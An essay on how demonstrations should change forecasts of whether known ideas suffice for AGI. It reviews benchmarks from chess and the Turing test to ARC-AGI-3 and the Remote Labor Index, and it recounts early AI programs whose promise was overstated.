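A forecaster who concluded in December 1942 that a plutonium bomb needed only larger reactors and a gun would have been wrong. The xenon problem resembled a failing that appears only at scale, and spare capacity was enough to fix it. The plutonium-240 problem revealed a missing ingredient, because no amount of extra plutonium would have made the gun fast enough. That ingredient was implosion, which researchers had already thought of, but they had to discover how to make it work.

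The failure of the plutonium gun refuted only one design. The gun still worked with uranium, and scientists were so sure of it that the United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without first testing a complete one. Known ideas could therefore produce an atomic bomb even while the project's plan for plutonium was failing. Similarly, the failure of one approach to AGI would not settle whether known ideas are sufficient to build it.

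### How much a demonstration should change a forecast

A prototype that doesn't prove the sufficiency claim can still make it more likely. Bayes's rule gives the size of the change. If H is the hypothesis that no ideas are missing and E is a successful demonstration, then

P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / [P(E | H) P(H) + P(E | not H) P(not H)]

where P(H) is the probability of H before the demonstration, and P(H | E) is its probability afterwards.

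Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that no ideas are missing. The forecaster expects a certain demonstration to succeed with probability 0.9 if no ideas are missing and 0.6 if any are. Success then raises the 20% estimate to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.48), or 27%. If the 0.6 were 0.05 instead, success would raise the estimate to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.04), or 82%.

| Chance of success if an idea is missing | Estimate after a success | Estimate after a failure |
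|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 27% | 6% |
| 0.3 | 43% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 3% |
| 0.05 | 82% | 3% |
| 0.01 | 96% | 2% |

If a system with all the right ideas would pass 90% of the time, the prototype is equally impressive in every row, but its weight as evidence depends on how unlikely success would be if an idea were missing. The last column also shows why failures matter even though they can't refute the claim. If a system with no missing ideas would very probably pass, a failure makes it much less likely that the prototype is such a system.

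The chance that a prototype succeeds with an idea still missing is also the hardest number to estimate, because it requires a realistic account of how an incomplete system could succeed. Benson-Tilsen complains that people rarely try to give one. When a result surprises them, they choose the best explanation they already had, which is often that the system is generally intelligent. History gives some reason to think the chance is high. Chalmers notes that pioneers of one AI method after another made optimistic predictions that ended in disappointment, and many of those predictions seemed reasonable at the time. Early AI programs often looked promising while important ideas were still missing.

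Several demonstrations can be much stronger evidence than one, but only if they are independent. If a system has a 0.9 probability of passing a test when no ideas are missing and 0.6 when some are, passing multiplies the odds that none are missing by 1.5. Ten independent successes would multiply the odds by 58 and raise the estimate from 20% to 94%. But if the system passed all ten tests because its training data contained similar problems, then after the first success it was almost certain to pass the other nine whether or not an idea was missing. The estimate should therefore stay close to the 27% it reached after the first test.

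Selective reporting weakens the evidence in a similar way. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success when an idea is missing, a developer who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of at least one success. Someone who sees only the best attempt and assumes it was the only one will raise their estimate of the probability that no ideas are missing to 82%. The estimate should rise only to 28% if they know that there were 20 attempts and that at least one was almost certain to succeed if no ideas were missing.

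## Tests that a decisive prototype would have to pass

Passing a test is strong evidence that no ideas are missing only if an incomplete system would probably fail it. Researchers have looked for such a test since the 1950s, and AI systems have passed several candidates without settling the question.

### Chess and conversation

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who had written an early chess program, suggested that whoever built a successful chess machine would have reached the core of human intellectual effort. Strong players plan, recognise patterns and learn from their mistakes, so it was reasonable to expect that a machine would need to do the same to beat them. According to Chessprogramming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*, Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years. It took until 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov.

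Deep Blue needed few of those abilities. A conventional chess program looks ahead through the possible moves, scores the positions they lead to, and assumes that each side will choose its best option. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking ahead three moves by each side means checking 35^6, or 1.8 billion, positions. Alpha-beta search, whose inventors include Newell, Simon and John McCarthy, skips any line of play that one side could avoid by choosing something better. In the best case, it leaves about 86,000 positions to check. McCarthy later noted that chess programs rely on having to consider only a small number of moves. Go has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, so the same search would have to check at least 31 million positions. Most problems outside games don't come with a list of legal moves.

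Chess is a fairly good test of intelligence in people, which made it look like a good test for machines too. Nobody is born knowing the game, so a person who plays it well must have a general ability to learn. A machine may have got its skill in some other way, as *On the Measure of Intelligence* points out. The paper concludes that no single task can show intelligence, unless the task is to acquire new skills across a wide range of other tasks. This also answers the complaint that critics move the goalposts whenever AI succeeds, since they may simply have been wrong about what the task required.

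Alan Turing's test, proposed in 1950, is broader because the judge can ask about anything. The judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then says which is the person. Turing expected that by about 2000 an average judge would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes of questioning. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of five-minute tests when the researchers had told it what sort of person to imitate.

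Passing a five-minute Turing test shows that a system can converse convincingly on almost any subject, but five minutes is too short to find out whether it can learn. A judge with a month could teach the human and the machine an unfamiliar job and see which of them improved.

### A battery of ten abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, proposed testing many abilities separately. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its cognitive abilities and its skill at each. The list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying how people's scores on different mental tests go together. Each of the ten abilities is worth ten points:

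| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that developers can't pass by choosing the abilities their system already has, because the list was fixed in advance. But the total score can still mislead. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90 points and no long-term storage would have a kind of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that adding up the scores lets a strength in one area hide the complete lack of another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores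 together before taking a root, would give GPT-5 zero because at least one of its scores is zero.

Even a system with all 100 points might lack one of the abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues describe "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness. For example, a model that can read a million words at once could reread everything a user has told it and seem to remember. This would work in an afternoon's test, but it gets slower and less reliable over weeks of work. *Definitional alignment* adds that the battery measures how many areas a system covers but not whether its skills transfer to new conditions or whether it can act independently. Developers can also train a system on similar questions, whereas psychologists assume that people taking an intelligence test haven't practised for it.

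The official page of the ten-part definition of AGI lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, although much stronger models have appeared since. On September 6, 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived, referring to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* notes that Huang didn't define AGI. Gary Marcus, a co-author of the ten-part definition, replied that Huang had offered no evidence.

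The scores are perhaps most useful for showing what remains to be done. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, sorted GPT-5's gaps by how large an advance each would need. They thought ordinary research and engineering could probably close all of them except long-term storage, which would need a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models. If they are right, the sufficiency claim was false in October 2025, but only one breakthrough was missing. Khoja, another co-author of the definition, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028.

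### Unfamiliar puzzles

*On the Measure of Intelligence*, by the AI researcher François Chollet, introduced ARC-AGI, a test of how efficiently a system learns something new. Each puzzle in the original version shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule and requires only knowledge that people have from early childhood, such as that objects can move and block one another. The puzzles used for official scores are secret.

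Chollet sketched a solver that would write many short programs, reuse pieces that had worked on earlier puzzles, and select the most plausible programs that fitted the examples. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that he expected neural networks to guide the search, because there are far too many possible programs to try them all. He thought a solver as good as a human would let people program a computer to do a wide range of tasks by showing it a few examples. He called this highly speculative and warned that the test might be solvable by unintelligent shortcuts.

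The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the secret puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations. All of that year's entries combined could solve 49%, so about half of the test required no learning by the machine. The best entry in the 2024 competition reached 53.5% using test-time training, in which a network adjusts its weights on each new puzzle before answering.

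Reasoning models then did much better. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reports that even the latest LLMs still did badly on the original puzzles if they could not reason at length before answering. This suggests that the test had detected a missing idea, because years of scaling without test-time reasoning had not produced good scores.

The foundation suspects that later scores partly reflect practice. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check its own solutions automatically, and train on the successful ones. When the foundation tested Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used ARC's number code for colours, such as 3 for green, although the prompt didn't mention the code or the name of the test.

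The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games that have no instructions. Players have to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score for a level is the number of actions a typical human needs, divided by the number the system needs, then squared. A system that takes ten times as many actions as a human therefore gets 1%. The best score at launch was 0.5%, by Claude Opus 4.6. ARC Prize's *Results* shows what happened next:

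| Model (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (July) | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (September) | 94.5% | 72.9% | 3.3% |
| GPT-6 (September) | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 (November) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

GPT-5.6 solved more than 90% of the puzzles but scored below 8% on the games. A forecaster who saw only the puzzle result in July could have concluded that AI had learned to handle unfamiliar problems.

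Part of the jump to GPT-6 comes from the software around the model. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% with the standard set-up, which carries forward only the notes the model writes. It scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own software, which also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 lost its reasoning after every action in the official test. OpenAI's added features contain no information about the games, unlike software written for a particular game. One such game-specific program raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another.

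Astra's method partly resembled Chollet's sketch. It recorded objects and rules in a compact notation of its own and used this to plan its moves. In a separate set-up where it could run code, it wrote a maze solver and a model of moving guards, then checked its predictions against what happened. But Astra is a general LLM, and it did all this without the purpose-built search system that Chollet had imagined. Astra needed fewer actions than the typical human on 96% of levels when using OpenAI's software at the highest reasoning setting.

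Passing shows that a system can work out an unfamiliar set of rules about as efficiently as an ordinary person. But the games have fixed rules and definite endings, and human players typically spent less than ten minutes on each. A system could pass without being able to learn a profession over a year or decide which problems are worth solving. ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

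### Rediscovery with the answer withheld

In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a test of whether AI can form new theories, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. The test would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and check whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026), in *The Einstein Test*, propose the same kind of test for known scientific breakthroughs in general.

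A system that passed could not have copied general relativity from its training data. It would still have had many of the ideas it needed, because by 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and a paper on how gravity bends light, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. According to NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, Elon Musk objected that the test describes superintelligence, since hardly any human could pass it. This is a good reason not to count failure as evidence against AGI.

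A system could also pass with a lot of hidden help from its examiners. They know the answer, so they might ask leading questions or pick out the one promising theory among 10,000 bad ones. Einstein had to decide for himself that gravity needed a new theory and recognise the right one when he found it.

The experiments so far have been too small to show much. Berecki reports in *Ništa od umjetnog Einsteina* that a project called Machina Mirabilis tried to rediscover relativity and quantum physics with a model limited to early 20th-century knowledge, and failed. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes Talkie as one of the largest models of this type. Talkie has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) published before 1931, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*. By the usual rule of six operations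 per weight per token, its training took about 2 × 10^22 operations, one five-thousandth of a 10^26-operation run.

Old text is also scarce and hard to use. According to The Decoder, the developers found in controlled experiments that training on ordinary machine-read scans gave only 30% of the performance of training on human transcriptions. Later knowledge also leaked into Talkie, which picked up facts about Roosevelt's presidency and the Second World War, probably through new prefaces, footnotes and wrong dates in library catalogues. Modern AI can introduce leaks too. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-1900 taught it to follow instructions using answers written by a modern LLM.

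LLMs may need far more text than existed in 1911, so if a model trained only on that text failed, the failure might show only that LLMs learn inefficiently from scarce data. Mishra, Sahu and colleagues avoid this problem in *AInstein* by giving modern models landmark discoveries as puzzles with the technical terms removed. This is much cheaper than training a new model, but modern models may have read the solutions and could recognise them even without those terms.

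Benson-Tilsen once suggested removing just one concept, angular momentum, instead. For an object at position r with momentum p, angular momentum is r × p. It stays constant unless something applies a twisting force, which is why skaters spin faster when they pull in their arms. Developers would delete everything about angular momentum from the training data but keep momentum and rotation. They would then give the model some examples and time to think, and see whether it could answer questions about angular momentum.

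A commenter expected a reasoning model to notice from a few problems that r × p kept turning up. Benson-Tilsen then looked into the history and called the original example underspecified and confused. Physicists had studied angular momentum in detail long before anyone defined the cross product (the "×" in the formula), so it was unclear whether to delete that work too. Kepler's law that a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times is equivalent to the conservation of angular momentum, so keeping it would reveal much of the answer, but deleting it would remove a basic fact of astronomy. Benson-Tilsen now thinks most concepts are spread across intellectual history in this way, which would make it hard to withhold exactly one idea.

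### Paid work

Employers and clients can judge whether work is good enough without a theory of intelligence. In *Remote Labor Index*, published in October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

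A high score is direct evidence of economic value, and it is hard to achieve through skill at exam questions alone. Astra nearly always beat the typical human at learning unfamiliar games, but it matched the professional on only about a fifth of the index's projects. The index would still not detect every missing ability. Each project starts with a client who knows what they want and ends when the freelancer delivers it, so a system could pass them all without improving from one project to the next or deciding what was worth making.

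The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% also doesn't show which ideas produced it. It supports the sufficiency claim if the developers used known methods, but outsiders would see the same score if the developers had used an unpublished new idea.

### A system that finds the missing ideas

A prototype that failed all these tests could still lead to AGI if it could discover whatever ideas are missing. To test this, researchers could give it an unsolved problem in AI, such as continual learning, with a fixed budget and no advice. It would pass if it produced a method that other teams confirmed worked. One success might be misleading, because the next missing idea could be much harder to find.

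The best evidence that AI could pass such tests comes from mathematics and theoretical computer science. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves under pressure, friction and outside forces. One of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems asks whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it need not, because its speed can become infinite under a smooth outside force. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies seeing that work. If Buckmaster is right, the proof is better evidence that AI can carry out a difficult idea than that it can come up with one.

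The second result concerns multiplying matrices, which are square grids of numbers. The standard method takes about n³ steps for two n-by-n matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Dividing large matrices into four blocks and applying his method repeatedly takes about n^2.81 steps (2.81 is the base-2 logarithm of 7). Later work lowered the exponent to about 2.37. In November 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the limit of the exponent is exactly 9/4, according to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Many researchers had expected 2, so a system that only repeated expert opinion would not have reached this answer.

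However, people had posed both questions, and a computer could check the proofs. A commentator quoted by NewsNowGR compares the Navier–Stokes result to finding a needle after someone else has built the barn and pointed out where to look. Hassabis similarly says that AI would have to come up with groundbreaking conjectures, not just solve existing ones, according to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*. In physics, *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026) reports that Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished research problems, and that several answers the physicists had marked wrong were correct. But the problems tested known methods, and models are still worse at choosing an important question or realising when to change direction.

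For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work, including research without an answer key, and graded the results by hand. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

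These findings are compatible with the mathematical results, because a reliable checker can make up for poor judgement. Suppose an AI agent has a 1-in-5,000 chance of finding the right idea for a problem. With 10,000 independent agents, there is an 86% chance that at least one will find it, and a proof checker can confirm it. Without a proof checker, another model has to judge the ideas. If it accepts every good idea and only 1% of the bad ones, it will pass, on average, about 100 bad ideas and two good ones. A judge that prefers its own side's work to better alternatives would do worse.

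Reactions to a recent proposal on quantum gravity show how hard it can be to judge a claimed breakthrough. In November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published the 83-page proposal, which he wrote with extensive help from Astra. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that Sam Altman praised the perseverance behind it, one physicist pointed out problems introduced by the AI, and another critic called it a publicity stunt. By contrast, nobody had to argue about whether Google DeepMind's system had solved nine open problems posed by Paul Erdős, because it wrote its proofs in a formal language that a computer could check.

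AI research falls between the two. Developers can check an idea by training a model, which is more objective than asking for opinions but takes much more computation than checking a proof. If each of those 102 ideas needed a run of 10^25 operations, testing them all would take about 10^27 operations. Small runs need less computation, but they can lead developers to reject a method that is better only at scale. And for an ability such as learning a job over several years, researchers would first need to design a good test. AI may therefore soon find improvements like the transformer, whose benefits showed up quickly on a translation benchmark. There is much less evidence that it could find an idea whose value takes judgement to recognise.

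### What would make a demonstration convincing

A convincing prototype would have to meet a minimum standard for every important ability, so that excellent mathematics couldn't make up for having no memory. At least one part of the test should last for months. Otherwise a system could pass by using a long context and good notes, and nobody would know whether it had learned anything.

The tasks would have to be new to the developers as well as to the system. Keeping the puzzles secret isn't enough if developers can generate millions of similar ones. Chollet suggested training a system on one game and then measuring how much experience it needs to learn several related games that its developers have never seen. The same method could work for jobs, with examiners choosing the profession only after the developers had finished the system.

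Independence from human help is a matter of degree, so examiners should record everything people contribute, including who chose the problem, who wrote the prompts and how many failed attempts people discarded. General software for preserving a model's reasoning could count as part of the prototype if it stayed the same for every task, but a tool that an engineer wrote after seeing the tasks would not.

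If the prototype fell short of AGI, its developers would have to build it at several sizes with the same method and show that it improved with scale. Existing results are poor evidence of such improvement. With OpenAI's software, Astra scored at least 96.7% on ARC-AGI-3 at every reasoning setting, which left almost no room for improvement. The Remote Labor Index leaves plenty of room, but the agents that scored 2.5% and 41.3% came from different systems, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of scale.

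Finally, other teams should be able to replicate the result. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that five figures in OpenAI's launch post for Astra changed after publication, including a hallucination rate that went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Independent testing can catch such mistakes, but it doesn't show which ideas a system uses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to "years of research and big bets" in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but doesn't say whether any of those bets was a new idea. To show that known ideas are enough, another team would have to build a comparable system from published methods.

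## Early AI programs taken as proof that the main ideas were in hand

In the 1950s, when computers could do only a few thousand multiplications a second, researchers were already claiming to have the main ideas they needed. Five of the programs behind such claims are old enough that we can compare what people thought remained to be done with what the goal turned out to require.

### Translation with 250 words and six rules

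On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program that translated Russian into English. An operator who knew no Russian typed in sentences, and an IBM 701 computer printed the English almost at once. Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, explains how it worked. The program had six rules and a dictionary of 250 stems and endings, each with at most two English equivalents. Codes attached to each entry determined when the program checked the neighbouring entries, which equivalent it chose and whether it reversed the word order. For example, the stem "ugl-" could mean "angle" or "coal", and the program chose "angle" if the ending was "-a" and "coal" if it was "-ya".

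Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, forecast that machines might translate texts in important fields in several languages within "five, perhaps three, years". He thought this would mainly take a bigger dictionary and more rules. According to Chemical & Engineering News (1954), he estimated that scientific and technical literature might need as many as 100 rules.

Rival research groups disliked the publicity and suspected that the computer had simply stored whole sentences. Hutchins finds that the program did apply its rules, and that with a larger dictionary it could have translated more chemistry sentences of the same pattern. But Georgetown had chosen sentences that avoided most of the difficulties of translation. None was a question, contained a negative or had more than one clause. The dictionary stored whole verb forms such as "is determined", so the program didn't have to work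 out verb endings. The sentences on other subjects impressed journalists most, but they relied on codes that the designers had written specifically for the demonstration. When Georgetown received money for a full project in 1956, its researchers studied the old coding for a few months and then abandoned it.

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, one of the first people to work on machine translation, had the more basic objection that translation requires background knowledge, which he thought computers could never have. *The Future of Machine Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1962) gives the example of "slow neutrons and protons". The grammar doesn't show whether the protons are slow too, but a physicist usually knows from the subject. His best-known example is "The box was in the pen", where the reader has to know that a toy box fits into a child's playpen but not into a writing pen. In *The Present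 Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960), he called fully automatic, high-quality translation unattainable, "not only in the near future but altogether".

*Language and Machines* (1966), a report by the US government advisory committee ALPAC, was similarly bleak and led to deep cuts in funding. Nelson (1967) quotes its finding that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". Hutchins argues that ALPAC misused the 1954 demonstration by contrasting its clean output with that of later Georgetown systems, which needed heavy editing. The demonstration had made success look close. Because the later systems had to translate text that nobody had chosen for them, comparing them with it made real progress look like decline.

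Macklovitch (1995) still judged Bar-Hillel's predictions "largely borne out". But LLMs now translate general scientific text well, which he had said could never happen. One of the ideas behind this success is older than the Georgetown program. In 1949 the mathematician Warren Weaver suggested that a computer could find the meaning of an ambiguous word by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel called this argument a "fateful fallacy", but Popula's *Machine translation* (2018) says that it accurately describes how modern systems work. These systems learn from enormous collections of text in many languages. Researchers in 1954 didn't have that much text, powerful enough computers, or a good way to train a large network.

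### The Logic Theorist and the General Problem Solver

Newell, Shaw and Simon's Logic Theorist searched for proofs in formal logic by working backwards from the theorem to be proved, using heuristics, or rules of thumb, to decide what to try. By 1957 it had proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics.

Their General Problem Solver (GPS) followed two years later. It compared the current situation with the goal, picked out a difference and looked for an operation that would reduce it. If it couldn't yet apply that operation, it made the missing condition a new goal. Someone who wants to drive to work but has a flat battery reasons the same way when they call a mechanic. The method applied to any problem with clearly defined situations and operations, including the puzzle of getting missionaries and cannibals safely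 across a river.

In a lecture published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), Simon said there were now "machines that think, that learn and that create". He predicted that within ten years a computer would become chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most psychological theories would take the form of programs. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that reaching the necessary problem-solving power would take "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs. They were claiming that the main ideas were already in hand, though for a narrower goal than AGI.

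The mathematician Richard Bellman mocked the predictions in a letter, *On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell*. His "Principle of Optimism" for would-be prophets was never to make negative predictions.

In a more detailed criticism, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) pointed out that another program, by Hao Wang, had proved all 52 theorems in less than five minutes without heuristics. The theorems were therefore a poor test of whether a program had the kind of judgement people use. Dreyfus also examined Newell and Simon's comparison of GPS with a person solving the same logic problem aloud. At one point the person went back and corrected an earlier step, and Newell and Simon acknowledged that nothing in GPS corresponded to this.

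A later program for planning proofs depended on its designers, who had divided its twelve logical operations into eight "essential" ones and four "inessential" ones so that it could ignore unimportant details at first. Dreyfus argued that making this division was the part of the problem that took insight, and that people had done it for the program. In 1962 Newell himself wrote that most of the difficulties of organising such programs remained at least partly unsolved.

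None of the four predictions clearly came true within ten years. The one about theorems has now come true beyond dispute, nearly 60 years late. Searching and setting subgoals are still useful, but the programmers of GPS had to supply the knowledge of which steps look promising. Modern systems learn this from huge numbers of examples, a method that the "moderate extrapolation" left out.

### The perceptron

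In 1958, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt took a different approach with the perceptron, a simple neural network that learned to sort inputs into two classes. It multiplied each input by a weight, added up the results and output 1 if the total exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise. When it wrongly output 0, the learning rule added the input values to the weights, and when it wrongly output 1, the rule subtracted them. Mathematicians later proved that if some set of weights sorts all the examples correctly, the rule will find one after a finite number of corrections.

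In a public demonstration, a computer running the perceptron learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The *New York Times* reported that the US Navy, which was funding the work, expected that the machine would eventually walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious. Rosenblatt was more careful in his technical work and knew that his first designs had serious limits.

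In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved how severe some of these limits were. The simplest example is a perceptron that must answer yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. Let w₁ and w₂ be the weights and t the threshold. The perceptron has to meet four conditions:

- With both inputs off, the total is 0, so 0 ≤ t.
- With only the first input on, w₁ > t.
- With only the second input on, w₂ > t.
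- With both inputs on, w₁ + w₂ ≤ t.

The second and third conditions imply that w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t, which contradicts the fourth condition. No suitable weights exist, so training cannot find them. Minsky and Papert also considered perceptrons whose inputs come from fixed detectors that each examine part of an image. Such a perceptron can tell whether the number of dots in an image is odd only if at least one detector examines every point where a dot could be.

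A second layer solves the two-input problem. One unit in the first layer turns on if at least one input is on, and another turns on only if both are. The output unit turns on if the first unit is on and the second is off. Minsky and Papert knew that more layers would make networks more powerful, but suspected that extending the approach would be "sterile".

The difficulty was in training. A unit with a sharp threshold usually gives the same output after a tiny change to a weight, so there is no slope for working out which way to adjust the weight. Replacing the threshold with a smooth curve provides a slope, which lets backpropagation train the earlier layers too.

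Networks with many layers also needed far more data and compute. In 2012 AlexNet had about 60 million weights and learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs. Training it at the IBM 701's speed of 2,000 multiplications a second would have taken several million years. So the Navy's expectations in 1958 depended on at least one missing idea and on computers that nobody could build at the time. But Minsky and Papert's guess about additional layers was also wrong, because the most capable AI systems today are neural networks with many layers.

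### SHRDLU and the world of blocks

Terry Winograd finished SHRDLU at MIT around 1970. It carried on typed conversations in English about a simulated table with coloured blocks, pyramids and a box. A user could tell it to pick up a big red block, and it would first move anything on top. It could work out what "it" referred to, answer questions about the scene and explain an earlier move by naming the goal behind it.

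SHRDLU combined grammar, meaning and planning, which other programs usually handled separately. It treated the meaning of a phrase as a small procedure. For "a big red block", the program searched its list of objects for one that was a block, was red and was big. If the phrase was part of a command, the planner then worked backwards from the requested result, much as GPS did.

Many people took Winograd's program, SHRDLU, as a sign that its methods would extend to more of the world, though Winograd did not claim to have solved language. Minsky and Papert supported the study of "micro-worlds" like SHRDLU's world of blocks, where researchers could work out the principles of intelligence before moving on to more complicated settings. The remaining work would then be to build larger worlds and connect them.

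Dreyfus objected that everyday life isn't made of separate small worlds. A program can know everything about a world of blocks because its designers decide which facts exist there, but a program can't understand a purchase in a shop without knowing something about money, property, wanting things and other people. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) finds a similar point in Searle's criticism of early AI. Labels such as "red" and "block" made SHRDLU seem to understand more than it did, because it couldn't use those concepts in a more general environment.

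Later work supported the objection. SHRDLU had a complete list of everything on its table, so if it found no block on the pyramid, it could conclude that there was none. A program in an ordinary kitchen can't assume that its list is complete. Nobody managed to extend SHRDLU's methods to ordinary conversation, and Winograd himself became a prominent critic of the approach. LLMs can now discuss blocks, kitchens and shops, but they learned to do so from text, without programmers writing a procedure for each word.

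### Cyc and the claim that only knowledge was missing

Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to give a computer the common sense that programs like SHRDLU lacked. Its staff entered everyday facts and rules by hand in a formal language. For example, Cyc could combine the rules that every tree is a plant and that plants eventually die to infer that trees eventually die.

Of the five claims, Cyc's was the clearest statement that the remaining work was mostly labour. In "On the Thresholds of Knowledge", Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum argued that competence comes mainly from knowing a great deal, and less from clever methods of reasoning. Specialised programs had performed well on problems such as identifying molecules because their designers had given them expert knowledge. They failed outside their specialities because they lacked the general knowledge that people have.

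Lenat and Feigenbaum also explained why the machine couldn't learn all this from the start. People most easily learn what they almost know already, so a program that knows very little can't learn much. Staff would therefore have to enter knowledge until Cyc knew enough to learn by reading and asking questions. After that, it could reach the limits of human knowledge and begin making discoveries of its own. Lenat planned the first stage as a ten-year project.

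A company could afford to have a million rules entered into Cyc. Someone who enters a rule every ten minutes for 2,000 hours a year will enter 12,000 rules a year, so a million would take about 83 years of one person's work. But the claim was hard to refute because nobody knew how many rules would be enough, so slow progress could always mean that Cyc needed more.

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith objected that Lenat and Feigenbaum had gone almost directly from broad intuitions about knowledge to an engineering plan, skipping most of the difficult theory in between. That theory would have to address how the meaning of a sentence often depends on who uses it, where and for what purpose. Cyc's designers ran into part of this problem when they found that no single consistent set of rules would work. For example, vampires don't exist, but a program discussing *Dracula* has to know that Dracula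 is one. The designers therefore divided Cyc's knowledge into many separate contexts.

Cyc continued for decades and found some commercial uses. Its staff entered millions of rules and facts, but it never reached the point where it could learn most of what it needed by reading. Lenat and Feigenbaum were right that a general system needs an enormous amount of everyday knowledge, but wrong that it needs a base of common sense before it can learn the rest from text. They were missing a way for a system to learn from text while it still knows almost nothing. An LLM starts with random weights and learns both language and facts by predicting text.

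### The combinatorial explosion

In 1973 the applied mathematician James Lighthill published a highly critical review of AI for Britain's Science Research Council. He blamed many of the field's failures on the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program has to consider as a problem gets larger.

Suppose a program is looking for a proof and can apply any of ten rules at each step. There are 100,000 sequences of five steps and 10^20 sequences of 20 steps. A computer 1,000 times as fast could search only three steps further in the same time. The number of ways to stack blocks also grows quickly. Three blocks can form 13 arrangements of stacks, ignoring where each stack sits on the table. Ten blocks can form about 59 million, and 20 can form about 3 × 10^20.

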